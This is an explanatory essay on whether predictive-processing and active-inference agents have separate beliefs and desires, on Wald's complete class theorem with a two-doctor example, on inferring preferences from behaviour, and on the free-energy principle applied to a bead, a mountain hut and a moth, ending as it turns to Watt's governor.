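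The best argument for Clark's view is that a state can change from a goal into a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues, who include Clark, give the example of a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, which starts out as a goal. When she discovers that she isn't very good at it, she lowers her expectation, and the goal becomes more like a belief. They call direction of fit "a constant negotiation" that depends on how confident the agent is of reaching the expected state. A theory with separate beliefs and desires has to explain why her ambition falls with her estimate of her ability, while Clark needs only one state that changes.

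Other researchers hold similar views. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a 2018 paper on motivation, equates the incentive value of an outcome with its prior log-probability, so the brain needs no separate record of value. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* also gives emotion a role in setting precision, and adds that agents therefore experience their surroundings as full of inviting things to do.

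However, the maths example leaves out the child's disappointment. Suppose a 90% probability of top marks represents both her ambition and her forecast, and it falls to 30% after some poor results. She now wants top marks much less, and the next poor result is neither a surprise nor a setback. Some children do react like this, but a single number can't describe those who go on wishing they were good at maths while believing they aren't.

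### Reaching for a mug

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, apply the same objection to a simple movement. Someone who reaches for a mug has to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. A single prediction can't do both, since moving the arm requires the brain to discount evidence that the hand hasn't arrived. Yet people do monitor their movements, because they can correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control*, a 2026 paper, makes the same argument about speech, since people also correct errors as they talk.

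A. J. Miller Tate, whom Junker and colleagues cite for an account of motivation based on unrevisable predictions, offers a way around this. The agent firmly predicts that it will pick up the mug. From this it derives precise predictions about its muscles and joints, which move the arm, and imprecise predictions about what it will see, which visual input can easily correct. If somebody nudges the mug, the agent updates its estimate of the mug's position and changes the arm's course, but it still predicts that it will pick up the mug.

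This explains the correction, but only because the agent now has two states. One tracks where the mug is and responds to evidence, while the other represents the mug in the agent's hand and doesn't respond to evidence that the hand is still empty. Both are predictions, as Clark requires, but they do the separate jobs that Yon and colleagues assign to beliefs and desires. They accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that the distinction could be missing from every level.

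They also cite addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with an addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions they believe have no effect. Clark could answer that an addicted person has one prediction about what they will do and another about how it will feel. Yon and colleagues describe "wanting" as an expectation about one's future actions, so the clinical evidence supports two mechanisms but doesn't show that either uses anything other than predictions. The mug is a harder case for Clark because the belief and the desire concern the same hand.

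### What tells the agent to stop drinking

An agent whose precise predictions drive its actions must also lower the precision of those predictions at the right times. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the agent's expectations about when to act and when to revise its predictions determine this, but Junker and colleagues worry that this account tacitly assumes a second agent that adjusts precision to suit its own wishes.

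In the contaminated water example, the agent can't set the precision by checking whether its prediction is accurate. If it firmly predicts that it will drink, or that it won't, it acts accordingly and the prediction comes true, whether or not the water is contaminated.

The contamination matters only if the agent has other predictions that drinking the water could make false. Suppose it also predicts, with 99% probability each, that it will be well hydrated and that it will be healthy. If the tap water is certain to make it ill, drinking it brings a surprise of 0.01 nats for hydration and 4.61 for health, a total of 4.62. Drinking nothing also totals 4.62, but the large surprise comes from thirst. Buying a bottle totals 0.02, so the agent should predict that it will buy one.

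This gives Clark a good reply to Klein. The agent keeps a few basic predictions fixed and uses them to decide which everyday predictions to keep, so it needs no list of exceptions. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, a 2022 paper, describes goals in much this way: some may change with circumstances, but those linked to survival are probably hardwired. But the reply still requires the separation Klein asked for, with both sides written as probabilities. To compare the three totals, the agent has to forecast the results of each plan truthfully, including the illness, and then compare those forecasts with the fixed predictions. If its firm expectation of health influenced the forecast, the tap water would look harmless. The agent therefore needs one probability of being healthy after drinking from the tap, which is close to zero, and another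 of being healthy at all, which is 99%.

### Is a goal an unrevisable prediction?

Miller Tate's theory and the optimistic prior both suggest defining a goal as a prediction that the agent won't revise. This definition fits body temperature well, but many predictions that an agent won't revise are not goals.

Some perceptual beliefs resist evidence without being goals. People who look at the inside of a hollow mask usually see a face that sticks out towards them, even after they are told that it is hollow. The visual system's assumption that faces are convex persists despite the evidence, but nobody wants the mask to be convex or tries to make it so. Yon and colleagues note that it can make sense to hold on to a hypothesis when the evidence is noisy or the world is likely to be stable. A driver in thick fog who knows that the road bends left may trust memory over a blurred view, without caring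 which way the road bends.

Delusions are a more extreme example. A person with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Relatives and doctors usually can't argue them out of it. The belief can be terrifying, and it would be wrong to call it a goal just because it is hard to change.

Miller Tate's full theory gives a partial answer, since it requires the unrevisable prediction to generate precise predictions about the body's own movements. The assumption about faces generates none, so it doesn't count as a goal. A person with Capgras delusion may well act on it, for example by calling the police, but they don't act to make it true. This improves on the simple definition, but a prediction now counts as a goal mostly because of its connection to movement, which is the second half of Smith's account of desire. The prediction's resistance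 to revision explains only why the agent can't deal with the mismatch by changing its mind.

Stubbornness isn't necessary either, at least if it means never revising a goal, because people give up goals all the time. A student abandons medicine after fainting at the sight of blood, and a walker turns back when the path is flooded. A goal only has to resist evidence that it isn't yet true. The walker can see that the summit is still ahead and keep the goal of reaching it, but evidence that the summit is out of reach, or that it isn't worth the climb, can still end the goal. Miller Tate's definition of how an action begins needs only this weaker condition, because it concerns what happens while the prediction lasts.

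Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish between these kinds of evidence. A slow start and a flooded path are both evidence against an ordinary prediction that the walker will be at the summit by noon, and they differ only in strength. An agent that ignores the first but responds to the second needs some further rule, and Klein argues that this rule can't be Bayesian updating of the prediction itself.

Desires can also change without new evidence about the thing desired. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a *LessWrong* post, compares situations in which an animal does or doesn't adapt its behaviour to its bodily state. In the salt experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, although they had never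 tasted the salty water while short of sodium.

The experiment fits the view that wanting and predicting can vary separately, but it doesn't refute a theory of fixed predictions. A rat might always predict a normal sodium level and begin to seek salt only when its level falls. Its basic goal would then be the same before and after the drugs. The forum post warns that it is generally hard to infer how the brain works from such behaviour.

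### The standard by which an agent judges its plans

Junker and colleagues instead count a state as a desire if the agent uses it as the benchmark for choosing between plans and if it can change independently of the agent's beliefs about how the world works. They conclude that theories built on expected free energy include desires, in the matrix C, while theories built on optimistic priors do not, because those theories are supposed to do everything with a single kind of prediction.

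Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives somewhere entirely blue. Suppose its preferred distribution gives red 90% and blue 10%, and it begins its count of colours with one of each. After seeing 198 blue tiles, it forecasts blue with a probability of 99.5%. The next blue tile has a surprise of 0.005 nats under the forecast, because the agent expects blue, but 2.30 nats under the preferred distribution, because it still prefers red.

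As long as every plan leads to more blue, the preference has no effect on what the agent does. It matters when the agent finds a door to a room it thinks is equally likely to be red or blue. Measured against the preference, staying has an average surprise of 2.29 nats and going through the door has 1.20, so the agent goes through. An agent that used one distribution for both beliefs and preferences could not both predict accurately and prefer red. If it learned from the tiles, it would come to favour blue and have no reason to open the door. If it did not learn, it would go on expecting red on nine tiles out of ten.

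The mark also deals with the earlier counterexamples. Nobody chooses plans by how convex they make a mask look. A person with Capgras delusion uses the belief to predict what the supposed impostor will do, not to rank possible outcomes. The walker's goal was still the standard for that morning's route, even if the goal later came to an end.

Junker and colleagues support their case with the example of a dieter. On the optimistic view, someone on a diet has to predict stubbornly that they won't eat cake. With expected free energy, the dieter can recognize that the cake would satisfy one of their preferences and still choose a plan that keeps to the diet, which is closer to how temptation feels. Their argument about ties is weaker. Junker and colleagues ask how an agent with only predictions could choose between two equally precise ones, like the donkey that starves between two identical bales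 of hay, and suggest that it may need a distinct intention to break the tie. They reject random noise in the brain as an answer because, they argue, it would make the options unequal. But the options can be equally attractive even if the process of choosing is noisy, and a donkey that noise pushes towards one bale doesn't starve. An agent that selects plans probabilistically already breaks ties this way.

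### Which active inference agents have desires

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, make a similar distinction between models of motor control, which need not contain desires, and models of decision-making, which do. The decision models have quantities that can represent what an agent desires and how strongly, although none is named "desire". The agent that prefers red desires the colour with the higher preferred probability, and the difference between the two log-preferences, 2.20, represents the strength of that desire. The trained mountain car belongs with the motor models because it never compares plans.

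Wilson and colleagues go further and attribute separate beliefs and desires to active inference in general, not only to agents like the one in the T-maze. Karl Friston, one of those colleagues, also wrote with Van de Cruys and Clark in 2020 that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. The two claims conflict if both are about every active inference agent. In that case the mountain car is a counterexample to the first claim, since it is an active inference agent with no separate preference matrix. The claims are compatible if the first describes agents that have such a matrix and the second describes the mathematical form that preferences and forecasts share.

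Storing preferences in a separate matrix, C, also does not guarantee that they are independent of experience. If an agent fills C by counting what happens to it, as the FrozenLake agents did, it still evaluates plans against C, but C no longer changes independently of what the agent experiences.

The independence requirement needs care because many ordinary desires depend on beliefs. The thirsty agent wants the bottle only because it believes that the tap water is contaminated and the bottled water isn't. Junker and colleagues' criterion applies to the preferences for quenched thirst and good health, and the desire for the bottle follows from these preferences and the agent's beliefs. Even basic preferences can respond to beliefs, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Lewis's principle requires only that beliefs and basic preferences can vary separately,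 so another fox could keep wanting grapes it knew were out of reach.

The mountain car has a goal by direction of fit, but not by Junker and colleagues' stricter test. Its expected motion works like Anscombe's shopper's list, since a mismatch changes the car's movement and not the expectation. But the car has no standard for comparing plans, and correcting its false beliefs about the valley would remove its goal. It is reasonable to say the car has a goal when predicting what it will do next, but anyone who wants to correct its beliefs about the valley without changing where it goes needs the stricter test.

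An observer who finds a 99% probability of drinking in the thirsty agent's model can't tell from the number alone whether it is a goal, a forecast or a fixed assumption. The observer can find out by interfering, for example by taking the agent's cup away. If the agent lowers the probability, it was a forecast. If the agent looks for water, the probability was working as a goal. If the agent does neither, the 99% was probably a fixed assumption. With an agent like the one that prefers red, the observer can read the preference directly from C, but only after establishing that the agent uses C to score its plans.

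## Two doctors, different beliefs and the same decisions: the complete class theorem

Two doctors see patients who may have a dangerous disease. The cautious doctor thinks 20% of them have it and that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. The pessimistic doctor thinks 60% have it but that missing a case is only 1.5 times as bad. The two doctors make the same decision about every patient, so someone who only watches them work can't tell how they differ.

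Treatment is worthwhile when the odds of disease, multiplied by how many times worse it is to miss a case than to treat a healthy person, exceed 1. The cautious doctor starts with odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The pessimistic doctor starts with odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the result occurs in sick people as in healthy ones. If the doctors agree on that ratio, both products change by the same factor and stay equal.

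Suppose a test is positive in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones:

| | Cautious doctor | Pessimistic doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Treats if the probability of disease is above | 10% | 40% |
| Probability before the test | 20% | 60% |
| Probability after a positive result | 50% | 86% |
| Probability after a negative result | 6% | 27% |

Both doctors treat patients who test positive or haven't taken the test, and neither treats those who test negative. Their decisions depend only on the product of probability and loss, so a higher probability can make up for a smaller loss, much as it did for the courier's optimistic colleague.

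### What Wald proved

People discussing such cases often cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, state it for a loss function that the analyst declares in advance. A decision rule specifies an action for each possible observation, and its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. According to the theorem, under some technical conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule (one that minimizes average loss under some prior) or a limit of Bayes rules.

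With only two states, we can prove this by drawing a graph. If a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, the doctor has four basic rules:

| Rule | Risk if the patient is healthy | Risk if the patient is sick |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 1 | 0 |
| Never treat | 0 | 9 |
| Treat after a positive result | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Treat after a negative result | 0.8 | 7.2 |

Each rule is a point on the graph, with risk for healthy patients on the horizontal axis and risk for sick patients on the vertical. A doctor can also choose between two rules at random, which gives the points on the straight line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex region (here, a parallelogram), meaning one that contains the whole line between any two of its points.

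Now pick an admissible rule, such as treating after a positive result. No achievable point lies below it or to its left without being worse on the other axis. If we add to the region every point that is worse than some achievable one, the region stays convex and the chosen point stays on its edge. Through any point on the edge of a convex region, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. This is called a supporting line, and its equation is

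a × (risk if healthy) + b × (risk if sick) = c

Every point in the region gives a total of at least c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the enlarged region extends upwards and to the right without limit, so a negative weight would eventually bring the total below c. Dividing a and b by their sum gives two probabilities that add up to one, and these form a prior. The weighted total is then the average risk under that prior. No rule has a lower average risk than the chosen rule, which is therefore a Bayes rule.

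The cautious doctor's prior gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Treating only after a positive result has an average risk of 0.52, compared with 0.80 for always treating and 1.80 for never treating. But the chosen point is a corner of the region, so other lines also touch the region there, and any prior from 2.7% to 31% makes the rule optimal. A test with finely graded results, such as the level of a substance in the blood, would round off the corners. An observer who knew the losses could then work out the doctor's exact prior from the cut-off.

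The theorem includes limits because some admissible rules are not optimal for any single prior. Suppose someone measures a length with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve, and the loss is the squared error. Reporting the reading unchanged is admissible, but every ordinary prior would pull the estimate towards some values. The best estimate approaches the reading only as the prior widens.

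The converse, that every Bayes rule is admissible, is not always true. Suppose a doctor who is certain that everyone is healthy has a test that never gives a false positive. Ignoring the test and following it seem equally good to this doctor, so both are Bayes rules, but following the test dominates ignoring it. This contradicts the claim in *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) that, for finite sets, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule. Polson and Zantedeschi exclude cases like the doctor's by requiring the prior to give every state positive probability.

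They also show that a sensible-looking rule can be dominated. A forecaster who always uses the observed frequency gives tails a probability of zero after seeing three heads in three tosses. If the loss is the surprise of the next toss, the average loss is infinite for any coin that can land both ways. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives a forecast of 87.5% for heads and a lower average loss for any such coin.

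### Any behaviour, or any undominated rule?

Writers often cite the theorem for a much looser claim, that any behaviour is optimal for some prior and some loss function. If a doctor treats only the patients who test negative, and the losses are 1 and 9, no prior makes this rule optimal, because treating only those who test positive gives a lower expected loss for both healthy and sick patients.

Under the looser claim, this doctor's behaviour can count as optimal if we change the losses. Any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is equally good, and treating the wrong patients makes sense if the doctor wants to do harm. Showing this doesn't require a theorem. A modeller could also suppose that the doctor wrongly thinks sick people usually test negative, but Wald's theorem holds the doctor's model of the test fixed, along with the losses.

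The two doctors support part of the looser claim. They make the same decisions only because their losses differ as well as their priors. If the pessimistic doctor also considered a missed case nine times as bad, the product would be 13.5, and 3.4 even after a negative result, so this doctor would treat everyone. The example shows that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs and losses when both are unknown, but since both doctors follow an admissible rule, it doesn't show that every behaviour is optimal for some pair of beliefs and losses.

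### Odd behaviour from odd priors

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) use the theorem to support active inference in *What is value*. They acknowledge that different pairs of priors and costs can produce the same decisions, but say that replacing costs with prior beliefs "in one sense" resolves this duality. For the doctors, we can similarly make both errors equally bad and raise the prior to 69%, which gives odds of 2.25. This reproduces all the doctors' decisions, but neither doctor thinks that 69% of patients are sick. The description is unique because the modeller fixed the losses in advance, so it doesn't show what the doctors believe.

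Friston and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that costs can't. An agent that always moves towards states of higher value can't keep going round a loop, but walking and handwriting involve this kind of movement. The limit applies to values that depend only on the current state, so a designer could still reward the agent for reaching a target that moves round the loop.

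The duality becomes a practical problem in experiments on people. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) want to infer both a person's prior beliefs and their loss function from their responses. They first state the theorem for admissible rules, but later say more loosely that "any given policy" is optimal for some pair of prior and loss function. They add that this pair is never unique, and propose that researchers restrict the possible models in advance and put priors on the unknown parameters.

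These restrictions can produce a single answer, but that answer may come from the restrictions rather than the data. Suppose an experimenter initially thinks the cautious description of a doctor is twice as likely as the pessimistic one. The experimenter will still think so after watching a million consistent decisions, because both descriptions predict every decision equally well.

Mistakes could provide more information if people choose like soft-optimal agents, as in some of the models Daunizeau and colleagues mention. Suppose both doctors choose this way and treat 98% of patients who test positive. The cautious doctor would then treat 40% of those who test negative, and the pessimistic doctor 25%. But if the chance of a mistake depended only on how far the product was from 1, the doctors would make the same mistakes equally often.

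In computational psychiatry, which uses such models to explain mental disorders, the theorem suggests looking for unusual beliefs behind unusual behaviour. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people with an addiction may reason correctly from unusual priors. Its example is a game in which players can accept a small offer of 9 to 35 pence or wait for an offer of 80 pence and risk getting nothing. The longer they wait, the less likely the high offer becomes and the more likely they are to lose the small one.

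Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated players with different beliefs. Players with low precision, meaning little confidence that their plans would succeed, behaved more randomly and often accepted too early. Players who thought they were unlikely to lose the small offer waited too long. The researchers suggest that addiction combines the two, which would explain why people with an addiction can be both impulsive and prone to risk. They had not yet tested this idea on patients.

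The simulations also show that similar behaviour can have different causes. A player with low precision accepts early, but so does one who overestimates the chance of losing the small offer, and the researchers suggest that this kind of pessimism may be involved in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Low precision also made the time of acceptance more variable, which could help to distinguish the two causes.

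Both explanations concern beliefs, but tastes could also be responsible. Suppose a player has one last chance to wait, and takes 20 pence instead of a gamble on 80. The player may think the chance of getting 80 is below 25%. Or they may put it at 40% but consider 80 pence less than 2.5 times as good as 20. When the researchers fitted their model to an earlier experiment, they estimated each person's two beliefs and how strongly that person responded to differences in value. But the theorem gives no reason to look for the cause in beliefs rather than tastes.

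*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, a 2023 paper on psychotherapy, goes further. It says the theorem suggests that any behaviour is optimal under some prior, and recommends asking what someone would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense. The question may well help a therapist, but finding such a belief doesn't show that the patient holds it. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) uses the theorem to conclude that every network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference. Roughly, this means that the networks' behaviour can be described as active inference, just as both doctors' decisions can be described with a prior of 69% even though their beliefs differ.

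Someone's reasoning may also be faulty, whatever their priors. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a 2014 review, accepts that any behaviour can look optimal under some priors and utilities, a difficulty it calls an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". But it says that some behaviour undoubtedly comes from broken inference, with dementia and drug-induced psychosis as likely examples.

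### Just-so stories

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that this flexibility makes Bayesian theories of the mind unfalsifiable. Researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data, so if people had behaved differently, researchers could have built another Bayesian model in which that behavior was also close to optimal. Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler alternatives, such as rules of thumb that work well enough. Both kinds of theory predict that people will usually do well, so good performance alone doesn't show which is right.

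One of Bowers and Davis's own examples shows how easy such a rescue would be. A disease affects 0.5% of patients, and a test detects 99.5% of cases but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only a 33% chance of being ill. They cite a report that 95 of 100 doctors, given this type of problem, answered with roughly the test's detection rate, which here would be 99.5%. The obvious explanation is that the doctors ignored how rare the disease was. But a modeller could say that the doctors reasoned perfectly from a prior of 67% that the patient was ill, which also gives 99.5%.

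Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the charge confuses models with frameworks. A particular model, with a definite prior and loss function, can be wrong. The Bayesian framework is a set of tools for building such models, and researchers should judge it by how many successful new predictions it produces. They say the same of the germ theory of disease and evolution by natural selection. They also argue that rival frameworks have just as many adjustable parts, but that these are more explicit in Bayesian models.

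The rescued doctors illustrate how to test a particular model. Suppose they use a weaker diagnostic test that detects 60% of cases and gives a positive result for 20% of healthy people. If they really have a prior of 67%, they should say that a patient with a positive result has an 86% chance of being ill. If they just repeat the detection rate, they should say 60%. So when a modeller chooses a prior to fit one answer, we can use it to predict the next answer, and that prediction could be wrong, provided that the modeller doesn't adjust the prior again.

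Researchers can also measure a prior separately. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum collected data on how various quantities are distributed and used these distributions as priors in their model of people's predictions, which left them much less freedom to fit the results. Griffiths and colleagues also reject the claim that researchers never compare Bayesian models with alternatives, and mention one study that tested them against seven.

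Bowers and Davis (2012) responded that a Bayesian analysis must start by assuming that people are close to optimal. They added that, although Griffiths and colleagues say they want to explain why people behave as they do, in practice researchers also treat a successful model as evidence that people are optimal.

Griffiths and colleagues are right that a model with a measured prior can be refuted. But their best example is of limited help in psychiatry, because data about the world can supply the prior only for people whose beliefs match the world, and the hypothesis about addiction is that patients' beliefs don't. Researchers need to measure these patients' beliefs directly, for instance by asking players how likely they are to lose the small offer.

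Researchers can also build models in which people depart from ideal reasoning and see which fits best. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* does this for a perceptual task. Each of its models uses one of three decision rules, only one of which is optimal, and may also include sensory noise, errors in estimating the prior or occasional lapses. By comparing such models, researchers can attribute poor performance to how people use their beliefs, not just to the beliefs themselves.

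### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't choose between the explanations by preferring the simplest when we don't know how rational someone is. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. The two doctors are then two combinations of planner and reward that produce the same behaviour.

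Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, since some planner will always turn that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme examples:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
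- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't reveal their reward, though it can for agents known to be rational. Whatever a machine does to serve someone whose reward it doesn't know, there is a possible reward for which it loses at least half as much as in the worst case.

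Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. Any such description has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three extreme examples contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account needs much more information. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to specify how much of each price reflected a real desire and how much reflected the digits.

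They also show that changing the sign of both parts leaves the behaviour the same. A doctor who wants to cure people and plans well acts just like one who wants to harm them and always picks the worst way to do it. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the extreme descriptions are close to the simplest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that realistic descriptions are much longer, and they support this with examples of how complicated biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

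One possible reply is that the shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing their desires and habits of thought, so the realistic description could be the simplest. Even a small difference in length could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a description's probability, so one ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But nobody has found such a program, and two minus signs might add only a few bits.

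Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. One method they describe as promising first assumes that a person is rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic errors. Other researchers, who wanted to infer what people think a machine's controls do, began with tasks in which the person's goal was known. Both methods add information about the planner that the behaviour alone doesn't provide.

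### How to tell the doctors apart

We can assume that the two doctors are rational, which makes the problem much easier. But some obvious experiments still fail. More test results multiply both doctors' odds by the same factor. Making needless treatment twice as harmful reduces both products from 2.25 to 1.125, so they still agree. To separate the doctors, an experimenter has to change or bypass either the beliefs or the losses without making a matching change to the other:

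| Experiment | Cautious doctor | Pessimistic doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a small prize for correctly saying whether an untested patient is sick | Says "healthy" | Says "sick" |
| Offer an exact test for an untested patient that is 0.6 times as bad as needless treatment | Orders the test | Treats immediately |
| Convince both doctors that 40% of patients are sick, then present one who tests negative | Treats | Doesn't treat |

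The prize works because it replaces the medical losses with a reward for being right, and the exact test works because the doctors disagree about how often it would prevent a needless treatment. Without the test, both would treat the patient, which the cautious doctor thinks would be needless 80% of the time and the pessimistic doctor thinks would be needless 40% of the time.

Both experiments assume that a prize or an unpleasant test matters equally whether the patient is sick or healthy. Suppose instead that the pessimistic doctor cares a third as much about money when the patient is sick and twice as much when the patient is healthy. Saying "sick" is then worth 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, and saying "healthy" is worth 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so the pessimistic doctor would say "healthy", like the cautious one.

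Giving the doctors new information about how common the disease is avoids this problem, but it works only if both doctors believe the information and it doesn't change how bad they think a missed case is. The experimenter could then vary the stated rate for untested patients. The cautious doctor would start treating them when the rate rose above 10%, and the pessimistic doctor when it rose above 40%. These thresholds mean that the cautious doctor considers a missed case nine times as bad as needless treatment, and the pessimistic doctor 1.5 times as bad. Dividing the original product of 2.25 by these numbers gives the odds the doctors started with, 0.25 and 1.5.

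## The governor and the drifting particle: does everything that persists have goals?

An experimenter can offer a doctor a prize or tell them how common a disease is, but cannot do either with a bead in a drop of water. We can still describe the bead's motion as the pursuit of a preferred state. According to the free-energy principle, we can describe any system that persists and has a boundary with its surroundings as minimizing free energy, as if it inferred what lies outside the boundary and acted to get what it prefers. If this description is a discovery about the systems, then stones and steam engines have goals. If it is only a way of writing equations, the same may be true of the goals that active inference attributes to animals.

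### A particle that drifts towards likely places

Suppose a laser beam holds a tiny bead near the centre of a drop of water. The further the bead strays, the harder the beam pulls it back, while water molecules keep knocking it about at random. If x is the bead's position along a line through the centre, then

change in x per second = −k x + σ × random knocks

where k is the strength of the pull and σ the strength of the noise. After a while the two effects balance, and the bead's positions form a bell curve around zero with a variance of σ²/2k. The logarithm of that curve is

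ln p(x) = −(k/σ²) x² + constant

Its slope is −2kx/σ², and multiplying the slope by σ²/2 gives −kx, the pull of the beam. In other words,

average drift = (σ²/2) × slope of ln p(x)

With k at 0.5 and σ at 1, the variance is 1. At two micrometres from the centre, the bead drifts back at one micrometre per second, and its surprise is 2 nats higher than at the centre. It drifts from unlikely positions towards likely ones, so we can say it seeks its likely states. In this description, ln p(x) has the same role as the log-preferences of the agent in the T-maze.

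The derivation needs only the pull and the noise. The beam and the water determine how often the bead is in each place, and the formula then recovers the pull from those frequencies. The bead's "preference" changes even when only the noise does. If σ doubles, the variance rises to 4 and the surprise at two micrometres is only 0.5 nats higher than at the centre. The bead's apparent preference for the centre is then a quarter as strong, although the beam pulls as hard as before. Once the distribution of its positions has settled, the bead's average surprise does not fall, because the knocks raise it as fast as the drift lowers it.

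With more than one dimension, the formula needs another term. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, write it as

drift = (Γ + R) × slope of ln p(x)

Here Γ gives the strength of the noise, and R describes a flow that circulates along lines of equal probability. If someone gently stirred the drop, the bead could circle the centre for ever and still be in each place exactly as often as without the stirring, so you couldn't tell from its log-probabilities that it was circling.

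### From the bead to the free-energy principle

The thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* presents the original argument step by step, starting with the bead's formula. The argument assumes a system with random noise at steady state, meaning the probabilities of its states no longer change. The system's drift then follows the slope of its log-probability, apart from any circulation.

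The next step is to divide the system into an inside, an outside and a Markov blanket between them. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once its state is known, so someone who knows that state learns nothing more about the outside by also observing the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside can influence, and active states, which the inside can influence.

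In a hypothetical mountain hut, the wall is the blanket, and each temperature is measured as a difference from its own average. When the wall is 4 degrees below average, the most likely temperature is 2 below inside and 6 below outside. If these proportions always hold, the most likely outside temperature is three times the most likely inside one. We can therefore read an inside temperature of 2 below as encoding a belief about the outside temperature, in the form of a bell curve centred on 6 below.

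Free energy is surprise plus the KL divergence between the encoded belief and the true distribution of outside temperatures, given the wall. We chose the belief to be that distribution, so the divergence is zero and the free energy is just the surprise of the hut's own state. Any drift towards likely states is then also a drift towards lower free energy. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call their proof of the corresponding result "straightforward by construction".

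Describing the hut as making inferences therefore adds nothing to the account of how its temperatures change. The hut's belief also cannot be wrong, because its most likely temperature matches the correct belief by definition, whereas the courier could ignore the radio and stay mistaken.

### Where "likely" becomes "preferred"

A goal first appears when Friston and colleagues score the paths a system can take by their expected free energy, as the T-maze agent scores its plans. A designer chose that agent's preferred sensations, whereas Friston and colleagues use the overall distribution of the sensations the system has. They say this distribution "encodes preferences" because it serves as the prior in the system's generative model. They also interpret the surprise of a sensation as its cost.

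Suppose a moth circles a lamp on 90% of nights and feeds on the other 10%. The lamp's light then has a cost of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and the taste of nectar has a cost of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. If each path always leads to its own sensation, these costs are also the paths' expected free energies. Exponentiating the negative costs gives back the original frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1. The costs were derived from the moth's behavior, so using them to explain that behavior is circular.

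The result would be the same if the lamp merely confused the moth's steering and the moth was slowly starving. Ordinarily, we can say that an agent with preferences failed to get what it wanted. Here the moth's preferences match its habits by definition, so it can fail to get what it prefers on an unusual night, but not consistently over its life.

Many researchers who use the principle to explain how bodies regulate themselves instead choose the desired observations beforehand, such as a body temperature of 37°C. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) shows that an agent is better at obtaining desired observations if it maximizes their probability directly than if it minimizes free energy. The comparison makes sense only because the desired observations are fixed independently of what the agent usually does. It also assumes that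 an agent could replace minimizing free energy with a better strategy, whereas in the argument about the hut, everything with a steady state and a blanket minimizes free energy automatically.

### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of a device that controls something without representing it.

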